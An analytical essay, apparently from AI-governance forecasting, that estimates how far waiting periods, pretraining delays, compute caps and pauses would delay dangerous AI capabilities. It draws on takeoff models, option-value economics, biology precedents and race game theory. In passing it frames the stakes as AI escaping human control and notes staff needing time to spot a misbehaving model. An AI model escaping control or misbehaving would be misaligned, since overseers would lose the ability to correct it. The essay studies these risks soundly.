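Here *S* is the level of software, *L* is research labour, *E* is computing power for experiments and *k* is a constant. The larger *β* is, the more quickly new ideas become harder to find. With these exponents, doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.46 times as fast, and doubling both labour and computing power makes it twice as fast.

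The equation describes a feedback loop because *L* includes AI labour. Better software makes that labour more productive, which improves the software further.

According to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the loop speeds up only if *r*, the returns to software research, is above 1. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of *S* doubles the work it gets through in a week. If the next doubling requires 1.5 times as much work as the last, it takes three quarters as long, so *r* is above 1. If it requires three times as much work, it takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows down. Two things lower *r*. Ideas get harder to find, and each extra researcher working in parallel adds less. Forethought also assumes that progress slows as software approaches its physical limits, whatever *r* was at the start.

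*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) introduced the AI Futures Project's model, which separates coding from research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments. In the model, four times as many coders do only about twice as much useful work, and the best researcher in a thousand gets 3.7 times as much from an experiment as the median researcher.

The model originally dated its milestones by starting from the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to start from how much AI speeds up software engineers, partly because nobody knew what task length would amount to full automation of coding. They estimate how quickly the amount by which this speed-up exceeds 1x is doubling, and extend that trend. This is an improvement, but it relies on one of the quantities that AI companies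 find hardest to measure.

### What a waiting period delays

Lifland gives results for two milestones. The first is full automation of AI research, when AI does it as well as the best people. The second is automation of nearly all white-collar work.

If every frontier model had to wait 60 to 90 days before helping with capabilities research, the median delay would be about 2 months for the first milestone and 3.5 to 5 months for the second. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept it up throughout, would delay the first by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4. Lifland calls the assumptions behind the longer wait generous, because they have the wait starting in January 2027 and applying to every small improvement.

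Gould and Bostock used the same model to estimate delays to a later milestone, superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Their figures agree well with Lifland's, but they aren't an independent check, since any mistake in the model would affect both.

A simplified example shows why the delay can be shorter or longer than the wait. Suppose each new generation of models takes 16 units of research to build, and each generation does research twice as fast as the last. Today's models do one unit a week, so their successor takes 16 weeks, the next generation 8 and the one after that 4.

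Now add a two-week wait. When the successor is ready, researchers spend two more weeks with the old model and complete 2 units instead of 4. They need an extra week to make up the difference, so the next generation takes 9 weeks instead of 8. The following generation takes 5 weeks instead of 4. Each two-week wait costs one week, and in general

delay = wait × (1 − old research speed / new research speed).

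A 14-day wait delays research by little more than a day if the new model speeds up research by only 10%, but by almost 13 days if the model speeds it up tenfold. These delays add up over several generations, and they add up faster when each generation is a bigger improvement, which is why the second milestone is delayed more than the first. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, between 1.5 and 3 months of the delay comes after AI research is fully automated, when a company may most need extra time to check its models.

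Häggström, a mathematician who wants AI companies to stop, made a simpler calculation. If Anthropic's AI goes through six more generations between the start of rapid self-improvement and the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it, a 14-day wait for each generation gives the world 84 days. He assumes no progress happens during the waits and thinks six generations may well be a gross overestimate.

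His arithmetic overstates the delay from Anthropic's waits. Researchers keep working with the previous model, so the old speed in the formula isn't zero. If each generation doubled the speed of research, six waits would delay research by 42 days instead of 84. That is close to Gould and Bostock's 37, although the doubling and the six generations are both guesses.

### Why a six-week delay yields two or three days

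Anthropic's pretraining delay looks longer than its 14-day wait, but Lifland's median estimate is that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. He thinks this is slightly too low.

One reason is that the company can keep improving its existing models with reinforcement learning. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce an AI that can fully automate AI research. If so, the company might not need the postponed model to reach the first milestone.

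Research also continues during the delay, so the run starts with better methods. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, six weeks of research make each chip about 1.3 times as productive. A run that would have taken 12 weeks can then reach the same result in a little over nine weeks, which recovers almost three of the six lost weeks.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes. In one, progress resumes at its old rate after a pause, so a six-week pause delays it by six weeks. In the other, the company catches up with where it would have been and loses nothing. Lifland's estimate of 2 to 3 days lost out of 42 is very near the second extreme, and implies that Anthropic will make up around 95% of the delay. Amodei expects continuing research to make up only part of it. Lifland and Amodei may be thinking of different dates, since the next model could arrive weeks late even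 if dangerous capabilities do not.

A lasting limit on pretraining would have a similar weakness. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Larsen and colleagues support the idea but rate it below other ways of slowing down, partly because training after pretraining could continue. Companies could also game the measure, because a model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity.

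### What a cut in computing power delays

A cap on research compute limits both experiments and AI researchers, since both need chips. If a company cut only the computing power for experiments tenfold, software progress would become about 2.8 times slower. If AI did all the research and its labour also fell tenfold, progress would become ten times slower at first. The company would also have fewer chips for training its next model.

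An adapted version of the AI Futures Model estimates the effect over a longer period. Cutting computing power tenfold for experiments, research agents and training runs makes takeoff, the time between two milestones in AI capability, about 6 times as long, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. A four-month takeoff would instead take about two years. The comparison is with a company that keeps its computing power and staff constant, so the difference would be larger if that company kept buying chips.

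The slowdown is less than tenfold because the company keeps the models it has already trained, and better software gradually makes its remaining chips more useful. But it needs more software progress to reach the same capability with fewer chips, and the additional ideas are harder to find. If *m* is the factor by which research effort falls, the lasting slowdown is

*N* = *m*^(1/(1+*β*)) × 10^(*β*/(1+*β*)).

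The slowdown *N* is close to *m* when ideas hardly get harder to find (*β* near 0), and approaches the full factor of 10 when they get harder very quickly (high *β*). With *m* = 4 and *β* = 1, for example, *N* is the square root of 40, or about 6.3.

Most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today. The next most important parameter is how much software progress depends on computing power for experiments, which the modellers estimated by polling AI researchers. The timing of the cut matters somewhat less. If it comes two years before AI fully automates coding, the median slowdown is about 5 instead of 6. The model also treats training as one continuous run, but real companies sometimes have to restart from scratch. Restarting is harder with fewer chips, so a real cut would probably buy somewhat more time than the model estimates.

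Larsen and Dean studied a more modest cut. They roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's computing power starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI research rapidly accelerates itself, by a year. The company in their example starts at 64%, a little more than four times that limit. They published quickly and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

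Tadepalli's analysis gives another reason to prefer caps. METR had tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test their ideas. When he counts that growth in computing power separately, AI's share falls below half. If he is right, a company could remove much of the acceleration by limiting its researchers' chips, even if it lets them use the newest models.

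### If computing power is the only bottleneck

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) goes further and leaves labour out of its main equation. It studies METR's time horizon, which is how long people need for the tasks that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while computing power also grew at a steady rate.

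They assume that computing power for experiments is the only input to better algorithms. Together with the two steady trends, this implies

growth rate of time horizon = *c* × growth rate of research computing power,

where *c* is a constant. If the growth of computing power halves, the time horizon takes 14 months to double instead of seven.

To test part of this theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same training methods, so most of the difference between them comes from computing power. After accounting for model family and benchmark, a single straight line on logarithmic scales explained about 91% of the remaining variation. The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the paper acknowledges that two families are too few to settle the matter.

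In a forecast based on OpenAI's own spending projections, where the growth of computing power slows after about 2028, AI would reach month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. The forecast predates METR's 2026 measurements and its dates now look late, but the size of the delays shows how much a long slowdown in the growth of computing power could matter.

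The assumption about algorithms rules out software-only acceleration, in which AI researchers speed up progress without more chips. If AI labour doesn't affect progress, a waiting period gains no time, because researchers with an older model make discoveries just as quickly, but a fixed limit on research computing power would make progress slow over time. In the AI Futures Model, AI labour does affect progress, so waiting periods gain some time, and progress can continue to accelerate even with a fixed number of chips.

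METR's finding that AI caused most of Anthropic's current acceleration is evidence against the compute-only assumption. Tadepalli's lower figure weakens that evidence, though AI's share would still be substantial. Caps slow progress under either theory, so they are the safer choice for a company that doesn't know which is right.

### How reliable are the estimates?

| Measure | What it delays | Central estimate |
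|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90 day wait | Nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
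| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year |
| Tenfold cut in research computing power | The whole of takeoff | About 6 times as long |

Lifland says his figures for the longer wait have "high uncertainty" and are medians from wide distributions. The AI Futures Model has also had trouble estimating the current pace of progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's report implies AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large at less than 4%.

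In August, the most bullish of the forecasters gave fully automated AI research a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, all of them thought it would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They looked for the error in their model but reached no strong conclusion. The December 2025 version had put full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the previous one, largely because it predicted less help from AI before that point.

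Other reasonable assumptions give very different dates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) uses deliberately conservative assumptions and predicts more than 99% automation of AI research in late 2032. Even in that model, research output rises by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035 in most simulations.

An error in the dates affects some of the delay estimates more than others. A 14-day wait causes a longer delay when AI progress is faster, but never more than 14 days per generation. If progress is slower than Lifland expects, the delay is very short because each model is only a little better than the last. The effect of a tenfold compute cut is much less certain in calendar time, because it multiplies the length of takeoff. Making takeoff six times as long adds 20 months to a four-month takeoff, but ten years to a two-year one.

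### Days gained and weeks given up

Häggström and Amodei disagree about whether Anthropic has offered much, but they measure different things. Häggström measures the extra time the world gets before an AI escapes human control. He first compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the lower speed to 85 km/h.

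In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei measures six weeks by what Anthropic gives up. He calls it "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead and about a ninth of a 12-month lead.

A measure can be expensive for a company and still delay dangerous capabilities very little. If a pretraining delay makes the next Claude model reach customers six weeks late, Anthropic may lose business to its rivals even though dangerous capabilities arrive only 2 or 3 days later. Anthropic may lose fewer customers with the 14-day wait, because it can sell a model while it waits. Yet over the whole of takeoff, the wait would delay full automation of AI research about five to seven times as long as the pretraining delay would delay dangerous capabilities.

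If research recovers nearly all of the six weeks, Amodei can't count the full six weeks as a sacrifice, because Anthropic would also regain most of its technical lead. Its permanent loss would mainly be the sales it could have made by releasing a model earlier.

Häggström's standard is closer to the purpose Amodei gave for pacing, to gain "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities. Amodei calls the 14-day wait a first small step, so it is fairer to apply that standard to the longer wait he wants the law to require. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would gain 126 days, about a third of a year. An agency could lengthen the wait, but among the measures with published estimates, only large cuts in research computing power are estimated to gain at least a year.

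## Can a pause be undone, and what is the option to resume worth?

The time a company gains by pausing is useful only if somebody does something with it. Economists reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s while studying whether to clear wild land.

### Why waiting can be worth more than it seems

A cleared forest can't be restored, so leaving it standing keeps open the choice to clear or preserve it later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry in the same year, showed that keeping this choice open has a value of its own, the option value, when people expect to know more later. According to OECD's *Quasi-option value*, most cost-benefit studies miss it because they compare clearing the forest now with preserving it forever, and ignore the possibility of deciding later.

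Businesses face the same problem. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) imagines a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, but from next year the price will be either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At 10% interest, building the factory now is worth $300 after costs. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. The firm gives up a year of sales but avoids owning a factory that makes $50 widgets. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the lost sales would outweigh the benefit of avoiding a bad investment.

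An AI company's choice has the same structure. Suppose that continuing its research yields +10 if the research is safe and −30 if it is dangerous, that stopping for good yields 0, and that the chance of danger is 20%. Continuing is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, so a company that has to decide today should continue.

Now suppose the company can pause to run tests, which lowers its payoff by 1. If the tests are perfect, it continues only when the research is safe, and the pause is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. If they detect half the dangers, the pause is worth 8 − 3 − 1 = 4. If the company learns nothing, it loses 1 and faces the same decision later.

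A company can often repair a danger it finds, which adds to the value of the pause:

| What the pause achieves | Value | Gain over continuing now |
|---|---|---|
| Finds every danger and repairs it | 9 | 7 |
| Finds every danger, and the company stops | 7 | 5 |
| Finds half the dangers and repairs them | 5 | 3 |
| Finds half the dangers, and the company stops | 4 | 2 |
| Finds nothing | 1 | −1 |

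Avinash Dixit and Pindyck wrote the standard book on such investment decisions in 1994. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that their option value and the environmental one have the same formula:

option value = *E*[max(continue, stop)] − max(*E*[continue], *E*[stop]),

where *E* means the average over all the possibilities. The first term is the average result of choosing after learning the answer, and the second is the best average result of choosing before. In the example this is 8 − 2 = 6, or 5 after the cost of waiting. Before that cost, option value is never negative, because someone who learns more can always do what they would have done anyway.

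The option to resume considerably lowers the chance of danger needed to justify a pause. If the company could only continue or stop forever, it should stop only when the chance of danger is above 25%. If it can instead pause and run a perfect test, and the pause loses one unit of value, it should pause once the chance exceeds about 3%. If the test catches only half the dangers, the threshold is about 7%.

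The theory is less helpful for choosing the inputs. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than estimating the ordinary values correctly, such as the forests' benefits to other countries. The same is probably true of AI. Calculating option value won't do much to settle a disagreement about whether the −30 should be −3 or −3,000.

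### What could a company learn in weeks or months?

Amodei thinks pausing in 2023 to study alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. In terms of the example, a pause then would have been worth 1. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

Some safety work takes only weeks, such as Anthropic's repair of its training environments in April and the classifier it built in August. Both addressed known problems with fairly clear engineering solutions. Protecting a model's weights, one aim of the November delay, is similar, though it may take longer. It also fits the theory well, because a company can postpone training a model but can't get stolen weights back.

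A few months might be enough to find out whether a change in training makes a model more honest, and whether the improvement survives in a larger one. But a company can't fully test whether it survives without training the larger model, which has to wait until the pause ends.

The hardest question is whether today's methods will work on models more intelligent than people. Geoffrey Irving, a former safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Reed in June that the companies' plans for controlling such models could work, but nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If he is right, tests on current models could miss most of the dangers that matter.

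This is one reason people disagree about how long a slowdown should last. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, even with AI helping safety researchers, whereas Amodei hopes to reduce it greatly in one or two. Both could be right, because a risk can fall greatly and still not be very small.

Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts it at 8.3% of all later danger, a figure he derived from the AI Futures Project's judgements about a year of careful regulation. At that rate, six weeks would remove about 11%, or about 23% if the company also gave safety researchers the computing power it normally uses for capabilities. He assumes that giving safety research 20 times its usual share of computing power makes it less than three times as fast.

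People outside the company can use the time too. After the Hugging Face attack, Altman said slower development might give society time to "harden" around new capabilities, Axios reports. For example, if a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, a delay gives other companies time to fix the flaws in their own software. Outsiders can benefit even if the AI company learns nothing during the pause, but they need to know what to prepare for, so a secret pause would help them little.

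A company can also waste the time during a pause. After the August pauses, Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that companies needed to use the time for "serious preventative controls, which still seem to be missing".

### What resuming does not restore

A company can restart its research by giving an order, but that doesn't put it back where it was.

A company that resumes after a pause may have lost some of its lead, because rivals kept working. Pindyck points out that a firm can't always wait when a competitor might enter the market first, and the less time it has, the less option value should affect its decision. In the worked example, a pause with perfect tests isn't worthwhile if the loss from waiting exceeds 6. If the tests catch only half the dangers, the limit is 3.

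Customers may not come back either. Gan calculates how a company could keep monthly risk under a fixed limit with the least loss by pausing first and then following its original development path. In one case, the company pauses for 7.5 months and gives all its computing power to safety research. Its customers lose about half the value of its services over two years, but only 4.1% over five years, because service returns to normal once the company finishes its most capable model. A real company that turned its customers away for 7.5 months would probably lose many of them to competitors. It could avoid most of that loss by continuing to serve them with existing models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

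Researchers who want to work on the most advanced models may leave during a pause, and Pindyck notes that a company can't fully recover what it spends on hiring and training people. AI Impacts also argues that a very large training run goes better if the company has recently done a somewhat smaller one, so a company that resumes after a long break may make mistakes that it would otherwise have made earlier and at lower cost.

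Computing contracts are another fixed cost, because a company that has rented chips has to pay for them whether or not it trains anything. It can recover some of the money by using the chips to serve customers, but a data centre designed for one huge training run may be less suited to that work.

These losses grow with the length of the pause. A two-week pause is almost completely reversible, as OpenAI showed with its quick release of GPT-6 Astra. A company that stopped for a year could still resume, but it might no longer be at the frontier. Companies can therefore undo the measures they have tried so far, but the long halts that would gain the most time are much harder to undo.

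### How catch-up can cancel a delay

During a pause, unused ideas and better chips accumulate. This stock, called an overhang, can make later progress faster than it would have been without the pause.

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that four times as much of it makes research twice as fast. Suppose a company stops all capabilities research for a year, just before an 18-month period of rapid progress. It resumes with four times as much computing power. By his equations, it makes up about seven of the twelve months it lost and reaches the end of the period about five months late.

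Catch-up cancels most of a delay under three conditions:

- The company stopped only one input, such as large training runs, while its ideas and its supply of chips kept growing.
- It can use what has accumulated immediately, without having to practise on models of intermediate size.
- It removes the restriction all at once.

AI Impacts doubts that AI progress could realistically catch up in full after a pause, because later progress also depends on earlier progress. Better models bring in revenue, attract staff and help with research, and a company that pauses gives up some of each. Losing the help with research matters more now that models do much of it.

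A company also doesn't automatically catch up after a pause. In Gan's case, a company that resumes after a year can follow its original path exactly one year late if it gives capabilities research an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which leaves the rest for safety research and customers. So a company that wants to preserve the delay should cap the computing power it gives capabilities research after the pause, though competition gives it a strong reason not to.

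A company that catches up after a pause limits the damage to its lead, but it also brings the arrival of dangerous models closer to the original date. It can't both fully restore its position and keep the whole delay, though it can keep the knowledge it gained while waiting.

It is less clear whether faster progress after a pause is harmful in itself. AI Impacts thinks it is bad to rush through the last stages before very dangerous models, when safety researchers have the most to learn. Gan finds that a 12-month pause before the rapid period would lower the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points even if nobody learned anything, because the company would spend less time with each dangerous model. That result depends on his assumption that reaching an advance faster doesn't make it more dangerous, though he acknowledges that it may. It almost certainly does if staff need time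 to notice that a new model is misbehaving.

### When is the best time to pause?

felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, argues that a short, early pause may be useless. He describes a "critical window", a range of capabilities in which models are advanced enough for preparation to be most effective but not yet seriously dangerous. If a company pauses for six months before the window and then resumes at its old speed, it enters the window six months later and spends just as long in it. If it catches up while passing through the window, it has less time there than if it had never paused. To gain useful time, it has to be going slowly during the window itself.

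Gan is more favourable to early pauses. In his model, one extra month is worth

*mA* − *w*,

where *m* is the rate at which safety research reduces later danger, *A* is the total danger still ahead, and *w* is the danger per month from the model that already exists. At the start of the 18-month period, *A* is large and *w* is tiny, so a month of waiting is worth a lot. Around month 16, the value falls below zero. By then the current model is itself dangerous, and there is less future danger left for new knowledge to reduce.

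They disagree mainly about whether early lessons stay useful. Gan usually assumes that they do. If he assumes that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and that half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves to about month nine. A pause starting then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for one at the start, so pausing too early loses little of the benefit. However, the company follows its old path after the pause without catching up, so the result doesn't support a six-week pause followed by a sprint.

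Waiting for the best time to pause is also risky because that window may be very short. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three of the 18 months, so a company that waited for unmistakable evidence could have only weeks left to act. But a company that used up its lead on an early pause may be unable to pause again when it matters more.

felipecalerof concludes that, because nobody can be sure when the window opens, companies should slow down gradually and adjust as they learn. This seems the better approach for a company acting on early evidence of acceleration. A research compute cap that the company can tighten or loosen doesn't require it to guess a date, and it leaves part of the lead for later. If the AI Futures Project's forecasters are right about 2027, it is no longer too early to begin.

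### Could a temporary pause become permanent?

Some people fear that if a company or government pauses AI research for a few months, it will never allow the research to restart. Amodei opposes a halt because of AI's potential benefits and because he does not want authoritarian states to build it first. He also believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

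Option value doesn't support a permanent halt, because a permanent halt gives up the option to resume. In the OECD's example, waiting is always better than promising to preserve the forest forever, as long as clearing it might turn out to be the better choice.

A pause is most likely to drag on if nobody knows how to meet the condition for ending it. Lifland wants to prevent the development of existentially dangerous AI until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely, which could take decades. But if China refused to agree to a slowdown and seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

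A company can reduce the risk of an endless pause by asking what it is likely to learn in the next month. Suppose that each month of the pause in the earlier example loses 1 unit of value, and that tests catch half of the remaining dangers every month. The tests then gain 3 units in the first month, 1.5 in the second and 0.75 in the third. The company should resume after two months, because the third month would lose more than it gains, even though a quarter of the dangers remain undiscovered. If that seems like too many, the company has probably underestimated the harm they would do.

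A company that pauses alone is more likely to stop for too short a time than too long. Every week its rivals advance and it keeps paying for its chips, while the benefit of continued caution is hard to see. Government limits can last longer, but AI Impacts lists several ways they might end suddenly, including a court ruling or alarm about a foreign rival's progress. A sudden end would also lead to the most catch-up progress afterward.

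### Two pauses by biologists

Scientists have voluntarily paused their own research before. Two cases in biology show how such pauses can end.

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried about bacteria that might carry new toxins, resistance to antibiotics or genes from cancer-causing viruses. Researchers widely observed the pause. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments, but that the most dangerous experiments should remain off limits.

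The scientists used the time to work out levels of laboratory containment and plan the use of weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory, although producing a suitable strain took about another year. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders in June 1976. It began relaxing them within a few years, as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated. The episode is close to the theory's ideal case, because researchers could postpone the work with little loss, learn how to do it more safely and then resume.

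The second pause ended late, and at first only in some countries. In 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered bird flu viruses so that they could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work on H5N1, a type of bird flu that often kills the people it infects. In January 2013, after just over a year, the researchers argued that the pause had achieved its aims and ended it for countries that had decided on their safety rules. Scientists with US funding had to wait until the US government finished its rules.

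The H5N1 pause gave governments time to review their rules and researchers time to explain their work. It didn't settle whether the experiments were worth the risk, and few experiments done during the pause could have. People began arguing about it again, and the US government stopped funding new research of this kind on flu and two other viruses from October 2014 until December 2017. A pause can therefore overrun by many months, end without an answer, and be followed by a longer one without becoming permanent.

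Both cases show that researchers can stop and restart, but they are weak evidence about an AI company that stops alone. The biologists paused together, so nobody who took part fell behind the others. They could also describe the forbidden experiments fairly precisely and continue most of their other work, whereas much ordinary AI research makes models more capable.

Money is an even bigger difference. Most of the biologists depended on public grants, and the agencies that funded them could require them to follow the rules. In 1974, no company was selling products made with recombinant DNA. Frontier developers own or rent their laboratories, don't need a grant to restart, and earn their income from the technology they would be pausing.

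## What does slowing down cost a company that has rivals?

A frontier developer that stops alone lets its rivals catch up, a problem the biologists avoided by pausing together. The size of its lead limits both how long it can stop before losing first place and how far it can delay dangerous models.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of the next, both work at the same speed, and the leader stops for six weeks. The frontier, meaning the best model anyone has, moves back by six weeks, and the leader resumes with half its lead. If it stops for five months instead, its rival draws level after three months and carries on. The frontier then moves back by only three months, and the leader resumes two months behind. In general,

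delay to the frontier = the smaller of *pause* and *lead*,

so a single company can't delay the frontier by more than its lead.

Carlsmith calls a pause no longer than a company's lead over its rivals "burning a lead" and a longer one "dropping out of the race". A company might drop out because it refuses to risk causing a catastrophe itself, even if someone else will take that risk. Dropping out would also free up resources for safety research that others could use.

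This limit depends only on the nearest rival that keeps working. By Amodei's estimate of the gaps between rivals, one US company could delay the frontier by a few months at most, however long it stopped. If all the leading US companies stopped, the nearest rivals would be Chinese, and the limit would rise to between 6 and 12 months. That is much less than the many years Lifland wants, so he concludes that a slowdown probably needs China's cooperation.

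These limits apply if rivals keep working at the same speed when the leader stops. But some may slow down, because they train their models on the answers of the leader's models, a practice called distillation. The AI Futures Project argues that a US slowdown would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If a rival worked at two-thirds of its usual speed without new models to distil, a three-month lead would last four and a half months.

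### What six weeks could cost

To illustrate the commercial pressure, suppose a company has quarterly revenue of $10 billion, growing by 40% each quarter, but still loses money because it spends so much on computing power.

Suppose the company has also signed contracts to spend $500 billion on chips and data centres over the coming years, which is more than 12 years of revenue at its current rate. It can meet those commitments only if its sales keep growing quickly or investors keep funding it, so any delay to its next product is harder to accept.

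If a six-week delay postponed all of the company's growth by six weeks, the next quarter's revenue would be about $12 billion instead of $14 billion. That $2 billion difference is a rough upper estimate of the cost. The actual loss would probably be much smaller, since customers could keep buying existing models and continued research could make up some of the lost time. But losing even $200 million in revenue would hurt a company that was already losing money.

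Other ways of slowing down are cheaper. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers. A company that follows such a rule gives up future models but has more to sell today. If it has been renting extra chips at high prices, it might even save money at first.

### A model of reckless competition

Companies may take risks that all of them would rather avoid. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explains this with a simple model. Each of *n* teams has a random skill level between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

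A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who succeeds if *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *se* to it. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and its AI is now more dangerous if it does. The gain, *εse*/*µ*, equals the loss, *ε*/*n*, when

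*s* = *µ* / (*en*).

If this is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because a team that will probably lose anyway risks less by being reckless.

If everyone knows everyone's skill, the most skilled team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead in skill over the second team:

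*s* = *lead* / *e*,

up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety far enough to overtake. A leader in this model can therefore afford caution only in proportion to its lead.

With *µ* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
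| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' progress raises the risk here because teams often discover that they are nearly level, and the leader then drops most of its precautions. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that this knowledge can also lower the risk, because competitors who learn that they are far apart compete less. The overall effect therefore depends on the gap. Frontier developers are close together, which is the more worrying case.

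The model leaves out most of what makes a pause useful. Each team chooses its level of safety once, so it can't stop, watch what its rivals do and start again. Teams don't get better at safety by waiting, and none of them earns money before the race ends. The race also has a single finish line, whereas real companies keep releasing better AI systems.

### When rivals can respond to each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds several of these features. Two profit-seeking firms choose at every moment how fast to improve their technology, while safety improves at a steady rate. When the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

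If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and the two firms can't sustain a joint slowdown. At intermediate risk, they may race or pace. At high risk, only pacing is an equilibrium. The leader then moves ahead of safety by a chosen amount and pauses until safety or its rival catches up. It may use up its whole lead this way out of self-interest, without any agreement or law.

The model also gives the minimum disaster risk at which pacing is worthwhile. Suppose that two evenly matched firms' profits would grow at a rate of 40% a year if both raced, and that safety improves half as fast as technology can. The firms then earn more by advancing only as fast as safety improves than by racing forever if racing would carry at least about an 18% chance of disaster in any one year (a hazard rate of 0.2 a year). This threshold is very high because the firms count only their own lost profits.

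Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it releases them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by cheating. The apparent conflict with Armstrong and colleagues comes from how competitors use information about each other. Armstrong's teams use it to judge how much safety to give up, while these firms use it to check whether a rival is still holding back. That check matters more for companies trying to slow down together.

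*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a firm that stops can never restart. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if its rival does, but deep distrust or slowness in detecting that a rival has stopped can keep both racing until disaster. Faster detection can also backfire for a while, because it lets each firm wait safely for the other to stop first. The paper quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause that every competitor joined, he answered, "I think so."

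*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that if the winner gains a big enough advantage, fear of coming second can make competitors race no matter how bad the shared catastrophe would be. This conclusion fits a race with a permanent winner better than a market in which several companies keep selling similar models.

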